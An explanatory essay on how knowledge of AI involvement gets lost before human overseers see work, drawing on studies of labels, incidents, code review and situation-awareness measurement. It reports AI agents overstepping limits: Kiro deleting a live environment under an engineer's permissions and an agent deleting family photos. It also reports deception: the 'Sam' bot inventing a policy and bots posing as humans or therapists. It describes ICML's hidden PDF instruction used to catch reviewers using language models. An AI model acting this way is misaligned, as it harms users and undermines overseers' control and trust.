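The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an office produces drafts with two kinds of error. A slip is an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date or a misread source. A fabrication is a source or quotation that does not exist. Among human drafts, 8% contain a slip and 1% contain a fabrication. Among AI drafts, the rates are reversed. The reviewer has time to check each draft for either slips or fabrications, but not both. Each check catches 90% of the errors it is designed for and 10% of the other kind.

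If the reviewer checks a human draft for slips, the expected number of missed errors is:

*0.08 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.008 + 0.009 = 0.017*

If the reviewer checks the same draft for fabrications, it is:

*0.08 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.072 + 0.001 = 0.073*

The arithmetic for an AI draft is the same with the two checks swapped. The wrong check therefore misses more than four times as many errors as the right one, even though the reviewer works just as hard. Now suppose that AI wrote 600 of every 1,000 drafts.

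| What the reviewer goes by | Drafts given the right check | Drafts given the wrong check | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that people wrote every draft | 400 | 600 | 400 × 0.017 + 600 × 0.073 = 50.6 |
| Assumes that AI wrote every draft | 600 | 400 | 600 × 0.017 + 400 × 0.073 = 39.4 |
| Labels, one in ten of them wrong | 900 | 100 | 900 × 0.017 + 100 × 0.073 = 22.6 |
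| Labels, all correct | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 × 0.017 = 17.0 |

The first reviewer is like a judge who believes that his ban on AI is working. Telling this reviewer that AI writes most of the office's drafts would prevent about 11 errors per 1,000. Correctly labelling the drafts it wrote would prevent another 22. In this example, the general announcement provides only about a third of the benefit of correct labels.

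The table also shows how accurate the labels have to be. Every draft that gets the wrong check adds 0.073 − 0.017 = 0.056 missed errors. If *w* is the share of labels that are wrong, then:

*errors missed per 1,000 drafts = 17 + 56w*

Assuming that AI wrote every draft is the same as labelling them all "AI", which is wrong for the 40% that people wrote. Real labels therefore do better only if fewer than 40% of them are wrong. At exactly 40%, both approaches result in 39.4 missed errors.

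That limit depends on how much of the work AI does. If AI wrote 95% of the drafts, a reviewer who always assumed AI would miss only 19.8 errors per 1,000. One who followed labels with a 10% error rate would miss 22.6, and so would do better to ignore them. If the labels were equally unreliable for both sources, 140 of 1,000 drafts would be labelled "human", but AI would have written 95 of those. A reviewer who knew this would check all 140 for fabrications despite the label. So as AI use approaches 100%, labels have to become more accurate to help a reviewer choose a check.

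Labels can also be missing, even if every label that is present is true. If 300 of the 600 AI drafts arrive without a label and the reviewer treats them as human, the reviewer misses 17 + 56 × 0.3 = 33.8 errors, which is still better than assuming AI throughout. The advantage disappears once 400 of the 600 are unlabelled, because the unlabelled pile then contains 400 human drafts and 400 AI drafts, and a missing label is no longer a reason to choose one check over the other.

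More time would help more than perfect labels. A reviewer who could run both checks on every draft would miss a slip only if both checks failed. If the checks fail independently, the chance of this is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and it is the same for a fabrication. With 90 errors in 1,000 drafts, the reviewer would miss about 8, compared with 17 for one check and perfect labels. The labels would then make no difference to the number of errors found. They help in the example because the reviewer has time for only one check and has to choose which to run.

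### When provenance is worth having

Knowing the provenance of a draft helps someone find errors only if it could change what they do. In the example, it would not help if both sources had slips in 8% of cases and fabrications in 1%. The reviewer should then look for slips every time, and would miss 17 errors per 1,000 with or without labels.

With these two checks, looking for slips is the better choice whenever slips are more common than fabrications, so the label affects the choice only if the more common error differs between the two sources. Suppose that AI drafts had slips in 6% of cases and fabrications in 5%. They would contain five times as many fabrications as human drafts, but looking for slips would still be the better check for both. The label could still be useful for another decision. For instance, a reviewer who could not read every draft might start with those from the source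 that makes more errors.

The example also counts every error equally, although an invented precedent in a ruling can do far more damage than a wrong date. If a fabrication does more than eight times as much harm as a slip, the reviewer should look for fabrications even in human drafts, because the rare fabrication outweighs the eight slips, and the label again makes no difference. A court that regards invented quotations as intolerable may do better to check every quotation in every draft than to find out who wrote each draft.

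Some of the best evidence on whether real human and AI work differs enough comes from software. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions (short units of code) that people had written in Python, Java and C. They had models from the GPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families write their own versions from each function's description. Then they ran tools that search code for likely defects without executing it.

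Human code had more of the defects typical of old, much-revised software, while AI code had more defects that were simple and repetitive, such as function inputs that are never used. In Python and Java, the AI versions also had more security problems, and more severe ones, but in C the human versions had more of the serious memory errors. A reviewer who worried more about security because an AI wrote the code would be right in Python but could be wrong in C.

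These results support the assumption that authorship can matter to a reviewer, but they do not show that the best check changes with the author. The tools looked for the same list of problems in all the code, and the study did not include human reviewers with limited time. It also compared unedited AI output with code from published projects. In practice, a person may correct an AI's code before anyone else sees it, which could narrow the difference.

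A label that doesn't help anyone find errors may still matter for accountability, which the sums above don't measure. Given his ban, Neals would have had reason to want to know about the ChatGPT research even if every quotation had been genuine. Someone who has to answer for a decision may also need to know who can explain it.

### Where the analogy with aircraft modes fails

An autopilot has a limited number of modes that its designers can list, but there is no such list for AI involvement in a document. A person may write an outline, have a chatbot expand it, rewrite half of the result and ask a different chatbot to shorten it. If a pipeline has ten steps and either a person or an AI can do each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, even without distinguishing between AI systems. A model checker can handle far more, but a reviewer cannot keep them all in mind. Heymann and Degani's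 idea of compatible states partly solves this, since histories that call for the same check can share a label. But somebody must first know which errors each history tends to produce in order to group them.

That knowledge goes out of date. A transmission will respond to the lever the same way tomorrow, but a new release of an AI model can bring a different pattern of errors. Suppose a new model in the worked example fabricates in only 0.5% of drafts and still makes slips in 1%. Checking for slips is now the best way to review AI drafts, and it misses 5.5 errors per 1,000 drafts. A reviewer who sees a correct "AI" label and follows the old rule will look for fabrications and miss 9.5. To notice that the rule needs changing, the reviewer would have to know which model wrote the draft and how that model tends to fail.

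It is less clear how quickly error patterns change in practice. Improta and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had selected because code written for those tasks tended to have problems. The model produced defects on about two thirds of the tasks and security problems on about a third, of the same classes as before. So some weaknesses carry over between models. But because the tasks were unusually error-prone, the results are weak evidence of how often the model makes such mistakes in ordinary work.

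The people being modelled also differ. Rushby could base a pilot's mental model on training materials, and Bredereke and Lankenau could assume that pilots and cockpit designers agree on which events matter. A judge or an editor has usually had no comparable training in how a particular AI system behaves. Improta and colleagues argue that software reviewers must now check for kinds of error they were never trained to expect, such as calls to code libraries that do not exist. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, an earlier study from 2025, similarly argues that the standard ways of classifying software defects rest on assumptions about how people think and err.

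Without training, reviewers have to build their mental models from experience, and those models are hard to determine. The organisers of the research workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warn that current AI systems are opaque, adapt over time and increasingly act on users' behalf across files and applications, which may make it harder for people to form such models and for researchers to record them. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition assumes that the user's model stays stable, which they called a strong assumption even for a machine that does not change. Rushby noted that his method also does not address whether an operator has too much to attend to or struggles to recall the right model. The worked example has the same limitation, because its reviewer reads every label and always acts on it.

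## How the knowledge that an AI acted gets lost

The reviewer in the worked example missed errors because drafts arrived with a wrong label or none. In real offices, somebody usually knows that an AI is doing the work, as the law school intern in New Jersey did, but the overseer never finds out. Sometimes a person keeps quiet about it. The information can also be lost without anyone hiding it, for example when the AI works under a person's account or a dataset has no column showing which answers came from a chatbot.

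### Unclear AI involvement in 695 public incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of AI agents, meaning systems that act with some autonomy to reach a user's goals. The Carnegie Mellon University team took 950 candidate cases from two public databases of AI incidents and checked them against the news reports behind them. They kept the 695 in which something had gone wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it, and sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under more than one.

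They also recorded how independently the agent was working. In 453 incidents its autonomy was low, which means that a user took part in each step, as in an ordinary chat. In the other 242 the agent took the lead, and the user only handed over the task, approved proposals or watched. The kinds of failure most relevant to hidden AI steps are these:

| Kind of failure | What people could not tell | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
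|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | Whether they were dealing with an AI, or in what role it was acting | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Where information came from, or whether a person had checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | What the agent was doing, had done or planned to do | 38 | 19 | 19 |

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. When a chatbot's role was unclear, the confusion usually stayed within one conversation. For instance, chatbots on a Meta platform claimed to be licensed therapists, and the person who believed this was also the one who acted on it. A more autonomous agent can mislead a wider audience. A bot running on the language model GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week and posted hundreds of comments that readers thought a person had written. An engineer, rather than anyone the bot had been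 talking to, eventually identified it.

When AI systems had little autonomy, unclear provenance typically meant a single text with a false source. For example, ChatGPT made up Guardian articles and attributed them to real reporters. A suspicious reader could have looked for the originals. A highly autonomous agent may gather, rewrite and pass on material while people see only the result. Amazon created product listings for independent retailers by copying from their websites without their knowledge. The listings looked like any others, so shoppers had no sign that the retailers hadn't written or seen them.

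People also missed more of what an AI did when it had more autonomy. At low autonomy, they typically missed one action, as when an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. At high autonomy, they could miss a whole series of actions. One user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. An overseer at the end of a pipeline is usually at risk of missing a whole series even if the AI had little autonomy, because every step is finished before the work arrives.

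These counts include only failures that became public, so they don't measure how often each kind happens, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in size. When they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents. Hidden AI involvement is especially likely to be undercounted, because if nobody discovers that an AI wrote a report, that report cannot appear in a database of AI incidents. The comparison between levels of autonomy is also partly a comparison between older and newer systems, since most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent.

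### Agents with a person's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it.

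Amazon disputes the emphasis on AI. It blames user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected the cloud business "entirely false", although it had told the newspaper that a second incident had not affected a customer-facing service.

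Wang and colleagues write that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It is unclear whether such a rule covered this access at the time, because Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards.

Everyone in these accounts knew about Kiro, since the engineers had given it the job. But the case shows how permissions can hide the fact that an AI, rather than an engineer, made a decision. If an agent has an engineer's permissions, a system that checks only whether the engineer may delete an environment will give the same result whether the engineer or the agent chose to delete it. Amazon's defence that the same thing could have happened by hand is consistent with this. If somebody had asked a colleague to approve the change, the colleague would have assumed that another person had already thought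 about it, when it might be that nobody had.

Lost authorship is easier to count on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They propose changes to a project by opening pull requests, which others can comment on before someone merges them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, tried to find the pull requests that AI agents had written. They could not rely on account names, because some agents post under their user's login. The only sign of such an agent may be a line in the description, for example one naming Claude as a co-author, and anyone who edits the description can delete it.

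Selvanayagam and Ghaleb started with about 4.6 million pull requests that an agent might have written. They set aside 38%, about 1.7 million, that lacked the evidence they required: text identifying an agent or, for some agents, an account belonging to an AI company. For nearly all of these, the only clue was the name of the branch, the separate copy of the code on which the author had worked. Agents often give branches recognisable names, but a person can choose the same name. Some of these pull requests were therefore probably human work, and a maintainer looking at one would have had little evidence of whether an agent wrote it.

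AI work can also end up in collections labelled "human". For *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used a large public dataset that lists human and AI pull requests separately. They had to remove 1,044 pull requests from the human list because bots or AI agents had created them. They found these by searching usernames for "[bot]" and descriptions for the names of AI products, then checking each match by hand. An AI-written pull request with neither mark would have stayed on the human list.

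### Annotators and crowdworkers who use chatbots

A person can also pass off an AI's work as their own, as the New Jersey intern did. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, have a reason to do this because a chatbot can finish many of those tasks in seconds. Researchers use crowdworkers' answers to train AI models and judge what those models produce, among other things.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. Evidence from that period was limited. One much-discussed experiment examined only 46 summaries, and summarising is a task especially suited to chatbots. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research subjects, said they used language models for open-ended questions. That figure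 may be too low, because it depends on people admitting to something that many studies forbid.

Their own survey of researchers who collect such data ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 respondents who had run crowdsourcing studies with written answers, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to a language model. This is a share of researchers, so we cannot infer from it how many answers were affected. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the other 56 had missed the problem. The usual clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, and both can mislead. Nine of the 44 said that workers had told them. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

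Undisclosed chatbot use can defeat the checks on this kind of data. Researchers often give the same item to several workers and treat agreement as a sign of quality. This works if the workers reach their answers separately. If three of them ask the same chatbot, they may agree only because they share a source, as the two position estimates on the Royal Majesty did. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI answers, 14 noticed that different workers' answers were very similar.

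AI developers also pay for human judgement. For example, they may pay annotators to say which of two answers is better, then train a model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If an annotator asks a chatbot to choose, the developer records the chatbot's choice as a human preference. The survey's respondents were mostly academic researchers, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training work.

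The evidence from inside that industry is anecdotal. A 2026 forum thread started by Infrapink quotes an article in which two pseudonymous AI trainers admit to using chatbots for their tasks. One says it is easy to avoid getting caught if you tell the chatbot to leave out the usual signs of AI writing. The other says he did it while working for the training platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. These two second-hand accounts cannot show how common the practice is, but they show why a ban might not prevent it and a search for AI-like style might not detect it.

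### AI-written peer reviews

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers. A journal editor or conference area chair reads the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper. The area chair therefore oversees a process in which other people are supposed to have read the paper closely.

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a program to distinguish real 2021 reviews from reviews they had an AI model write. They then ran it on later reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, and from the journal Nature Communications.

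| Year | ICLR reviews classed as AI-generated | Nature Communications reviews classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 (0.1%) | 0 of 348 |
| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 | 1 of 287 (0.3%) |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 (7.3%) | 8 of 460 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 (20.0%) | 50 of 406 (12.3%) |

The tiny numbers for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the program rarely mistakes human reviews for AI ones. It might do so more often now if reviewers have started to write more like chatbots. But Shen and Wang trained it on the output of a single model and prompt, and it is likely to miss reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished. They also cite an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, that about 21% of ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. A 2024 estimate used a different measure, the share of sentences that ChatGPT had substantially modified, and put it at 10.6%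 for that year's ICLR reviews.

None of these figures measures how many area chairs or editors were unaware of the AI. Shen and Wang point out that reviewers did not have to say whether they had used an AI, so most readers probably had no way to know, though some reviewers may have mentioned it.

A clearer case is the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which let reviewers state a preference between a ban on language models and a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers did not apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the other policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid an instruction in every paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random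 from a list of 170,000.

They found 795 reviews in which reviewers who had agreed to the ban had used a language model. These made up about 1% of all the conference's reviews, so the share among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. They came from 506 people, 51 of whom had used a model in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. More careful users would have escaped the trap, since it mainly caught people who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, and news of it was public for almost the entire review period.

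Most of these reviewers could have chosen the policy that allowed some AI use, so a lack of permitted options does not fully explain what they did. Some may have wanted the chatbot to write the whole review, which neither policy allowed. Agarwal and colleagues do not judge the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. But 795 reviews reached area chairs with a false assurance, which is worse than no information, because an area chair who knows nothing about a review's origin might at least wonder about it.

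Requiring people to disclose AI use also has limits. ICLR required authors and reviewers for its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a language model. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that such rules in journals have neither produced reliable disclosure nor restrained AI-assisted writing. People who admit to using AI may also lose credit for their work, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

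Conferences can disclose their use of AI reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes how another AI conference, AAAI, openly supplied AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. In a large survey, people preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. An area chair who mistakes the AI's review for a colleague's can't take these findings into account, and may read a long list of small complaints as a sign that an expert dislikes the paper.

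### Copies that leave out the history

The knowledge that an AI performed a step can be lost even after someone has noticed it. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had found AI-written answers, 12 kept such answers in their data with a label, and six kept them with no special treatment. Anyone who later uses those six researchers' datasets will receive the answers as human work, even though the person who compiled the data suspected that an AI wrote them.

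Software loses its history in a similar way. When a developer accepts a suggestion from GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, the suggestion becomes part of the project's code. A class action against GitHub alleges that Copilot reproduces other people's open-source code without naming them or mentioning the licence conditions. As Wang and colleagues point out, the developer cannot tell whether a suggestion is new or comes from an existing project, and nothing in the code records which it was. A later reviewer may therefore not know that an AI supplied the passage, and even one who knew could not tell where the AI got it.

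A respected name can make it harder to notice that an AI did part of the work. Someone reading a consultant's report would normally assume that the consultants had read the works they cite. Wang and colleagues include the case of a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for A$440,000. Deloitte had used a set of tools built on the language model GPT-4o, and the report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

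Records of authorship can also be false from the start. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* mentions AI-generated articles that carried the names of real researchers who had not written them. An editor who checked only whether the named author existed would have found nothing wrong.

### The support agent called Sam

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support. According to eWeek, "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was designed to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the news spread among developers and led to reports of cancelled subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor cofounder, then admitted that a "front-line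 AI support bot" had given a wrong answer, and said that the company was looking into the bug behind the logouts.

The customers who cancelled were reacting to a policy that nobody at the company had decided on. Anyone who thought Sam was an employee could reasonably believe the email, because a human support worker may misunderstand a company policy but is unlikely to invent one. A customer who knew a chatbot had written the email would have had more reason to look for the policy on the company's website, or to suspect a bug and report it.

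The company's support channel added to the confusion caused by the human name. Wang and colleagues emphasise that customers took the message as an official statement because it came through that channel. Many of them would probably still have believed the email if it had come from "Cursor Support". Truell later said that Cursor now labels AI replies to support emails, which addresses both causes.

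Nobody had asked the customers to approve Sam's work, so they were not overseers in the usual sense, but overseers also rely on messages from familiar channels. A manager deciding whether to refund a customer might read an earlier email from the support team to see what the company promised. If an AI wrote that email and invented a rule in it, the manager could mistake the rule for a colleague's decision.

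### What "reviewed" means on a pull request

An overseer may know that an AI wrote something and still be wrong about who has checked it. Software projects often require a review before anyone merges a change, and AI tools now write many of those reviews. Duma and colleagues looked at who reviewed AI-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They then compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the projects that had both. The percentages below are shares of all the pull requests in each group.

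| Recorded review | AI-written, all projects (33,596) | AI-written, projects with both (9,616) | Human-written, projects with both (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Across all the projects, 84% of the AI-written pull requests had either no recorded review or only one by an AI. People may have read some of these, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues had no way to detect that.

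Someone deciding whether to release a new version of the software may see that a change has been reviewed and assume that a colleague has read it. For the AI-written changes in the first column, that assumption would often be wrong. About 39% of them had a recorded review, and in 59% of those reviews every recorded reviewer was an AI. The person approving the release might then skip a check, believing that somebody has already done it.

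Knowing who wrote the code does not solve this problem. An approver who saw that a person wrote it would still know very little about whether a second person had checked it. In the projects with both AI and human authors, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. AI alone reviewed 53% of the human-written pull requests that had a review.

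Even a comment from a person may not be a check. In the same projects, about 26% of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test. On human-written pull requests, under 2% were. Duma and colleagues counted most other comments as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They also found automated reviewers using accounts that GitHub listed as ordinary users, and removed more than 1,100 comments that the data had wrongly attributed to people.

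AI reviews of AI-written code grew quickly in 2025. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found fewer than 100 agent-written pull requests with AI reviews in the first quarter and roughly 80,000 in the third. Over the whole period they studied, they found 248,641, or 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify. The share was higher in Duma and colleagues' data, at about 35%, perhaps because those projects were more popular.

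In 84% of Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. A product that reviews its own work may overlook the same things twice, but the study did not test this or record whether people had also reviewed the code. The first AI review often came within minutes, so a pull request could already appear reviewed by the time a person first looked at it.

There is some reason to have a human check this code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests for up to 30 days to see whether they needed fixing. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes as for human-written ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Fixes were uncommon in both groups, at 3.7% of the AI-written changes compared and 2.3% of the human-written ones. The study did not test whether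 more human review would have prevented them.

The same paper contains an example of how a summary can lose the difference between human and AI review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Duma and colleagues for the finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests receive no recorded human review. But that is the share with no recorded review at all, and 84% have no recorded human review. A reader of only the later paper could conclude that people had reviewed nearly 39% of these pull requests, when the records show human involvement in only 16%.

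## Measuring what overseers know about earlier steps

Someone who approves a software release may believe that a colleague has read every change in it. To find out how often such beliefs are wrong, researchers have to compare what overseers think happened with what did happen. Human-factors researchers have long done this for pilots, drivers and medical staff by measuring situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), an overview of 14 systematic reviews, lists 38 tools for doing so. SAGAT, SPAM and SART are among the best known.

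### Three ways of asking

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes a simulated task without warning and hides the displays. The participant then answers questions about the moment just before the freeze. A pilot might have to state the aircraft's altitude (perception), say whether it is descending too fast (comprehension) and predict where it will be in a minute (projection). The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's records, and the task resumes.

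The freeze has to stop the whole task, as it did in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026), where people worked with a robot while wearing augmented-reality headsets. At three points the researchers whited out the headset display, told the participant to stand still and paused the robot.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends at least two or three freezes per session, at random times three to six minutes apart, with about 10 to 15 questions per freeze. Researchers often do not follow these recommendations. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people playing a game alongside an AI agent answered questions every minute. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), the simulation paused five times, and participants answered three questions about each robot vehicle, one for each level of situation awareness.

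In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay visible while the researcher asks one question at a time. A busy participant can put off a question. The researcher records whether each answer is correct and how long it took. A quick correct answer suggests that the participant either knew the fact or knew where to look, and a slow one suggests a search. Participants can therefore do well on SPAM by knowing where to find information, whereas SAGAT measures only what they have in mind.

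The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has no factual questions. After the task, participants rate ten aspects of their experience from 1 to 7. Three ratings concern the demands of the situation (*D*), such as its complexity. Four concern the supply of attention (*S*), such as concentration, and three concern understanding (*U*). *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula:

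*SART score = U − (D − S)*

Scores can run from −14 to 46. An overseer's score can fall when he learns about an AI step, even though he now knows more. Suppose a judge thinks an intern did all the research for a draft, and his ratings add up to 18 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for supply. His score is 18 − (9 − 20) = 29. Then he learns that a chatbot did part of the research. The draft now seems more complicated and he is less sure of his information, so his total for understanding drops to 14 and his total for demand rises to 14. His score falls to 14 − (14 − 20) = 20.

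Similarly, *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies comparing SART with factual questions found no significant correlation. In one study that recorded both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence, SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased.

### What overseers do and where they look

Researchers can also watch people work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. The team recorded whether participants found the defect, where they looked, what they clicked and typed, their heart activity and their own ratings.

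Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no evidence of the defect, and others saw such evidence and misread it. A log of their activity would have shown them checking, so Dissanayake and colleagues separate the oversight people think they are exercising, the checking they visibly do, and whether it works.

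The same caution applies to provenance, because a log can show that a reviewer opened a document's history but not that they took in what it said. Eye tracking has the same limit. Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods' simulator looked straight at the display and did not notice that the glideslope symbols were missing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation with any eye measure. Still, eye tracking can show, without the researcher asking anything, that a reviewer never looked at the line naming the author, which is good evidence that the line did not inform the decision.

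### The dispute over SAGAT and SPAM

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared how often each method detected a difference that researchers expected, such as one between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94% of the studies that used it as intended, and SPAM in 64%. SAGAT's rate was about 86% when Endsley included studies that had altered its procedure, for instance by asking questions only at the end.

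These percentages are based on the assumption that the researchers' expectations were right. If a new display did not improve awareness, a measure that correctly showed no improvement would still count as a failure.

Critics of SAGAT say that freezing a task disturbs it. Endsley found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 SAGAT studies that tested for it, but found harm in six of 15 SPAM studies. SPAM gives people a second task while they are still doing the first, which helps explain the harm. Sarter and Woods objected in 1995 that a question can remind people of something they would not otherwise have thought about, so the answer may reflect the question as much as their earlier awareness. Endsley's finding that SAGAT did not harm performance does not rule this out.

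The other dispute is whether SAGAT rewards a good memory, since participants have to remember what the hidden displays showed. Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. She suggested that SPAM might depend on memory too, since some of its questions concern past events, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no tests of this. Both arguments matter more in a pipeline than in a cockpit, because every question about an upstream step is about the past.

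The choice between SAGAT and SPAM depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a reviewer could open a document's history with one click but never does. Under SAGAT, the reviewer will probably get the question about authorship wrong, which accurately reflects what they knew when making their decision. Under SPAM, the question may prompt them to open the history for the first time and answer correctly after 20 seconds, and only the delay would show that they hadn't already known the answer. SPAM is better suited to testing whether the history is easy to find.

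Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) make a stronger criticism of Endsley's evidence that awareness predicts performance. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, they point out that Endsley gave a paper full marks if it contained at least one significant positive correlation, however many others it reported. The typical paper reported three correlations, from 24 participants. If the true correlation were 0.29, each would have a 41% chance of being significant, and if the three were independent, the paper would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.59³) of full marks.

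Endsley's average correlations, about 0.46 overall, also left out the non-significant results. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 results reported in 38 of the papers, the average was 0.29. In a larger analysis of 678 results from 77 papers by Bakdash and several co-authors (2021), the average was 0.26, and the plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.26 means differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance.

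This criticism concerns prediction, so SAGAT may still measure what people know. But it means that a label that raises awareness scores may not help reviewers catch more errors, so an experiment on provenance should measure both awareness and error detection.

### A question set for a pipeline

Consider an insurance company in which a manager approves payments for car repairs. Earlier steps read the garage's invoice, compare it with the policy, look for signs of fraud and propose an amount. Either an employee or an AI can do each one. To adapt SAGAT, a researcher would let the manager work through claims as usual and freeze the screen just before some of the decisions. The researcher would then hide the claim, along with any labels or history, and ask questions such as these:

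| Level | Question | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Who or what last changed the repair cost? | The log of changes to that field |
| Perception | Who authorised that change? | The permissions in force at the time |
| Perception | What has been checked since then, and by whom? | The review log, including which version the reviewer saw |
| Comprehension | Which error is most likely in the repair cost? | Error counts from earlier claims with the same history |
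| Comprehension | If the repair cost is wrong, what else is wrong? | The record of which steps used that figure |
| Projection | What happens if you approve this claim now? | The workflow's rules, or a trial run on a copy |
| Projection | Who or what could still catch a mistake after that? | The workflow's rules |

The freeze method is easier to use with a document than with an aircraft because nothing moves while the manager answers. But the recommended timing may not fit. If a manager spends two minutes on each claim, a freeze set for after three minutes would never happen, so the researcher would have to time freezes by decisions instead of by the clock.

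Researchers can use logs to score the answers only if the logs are accurate. They have to look up the claim's state at the moment of the freeze, because someone may change the field later. The log also has to record who or what acted, as well as the account used. Otherwise, a manager who correctly suspects that an agent was working under an employee's login will be marked wrong. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this by running every step themselves. In a working office, they would have to verify the log separately and drop any question whose true answer they cannot establish.

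The comprehension questions are harder to score because no log records which error is most likely. Somebody has to examine a sample of past claims, count each kind of error, and decide what to do when two kinds are about equally common.

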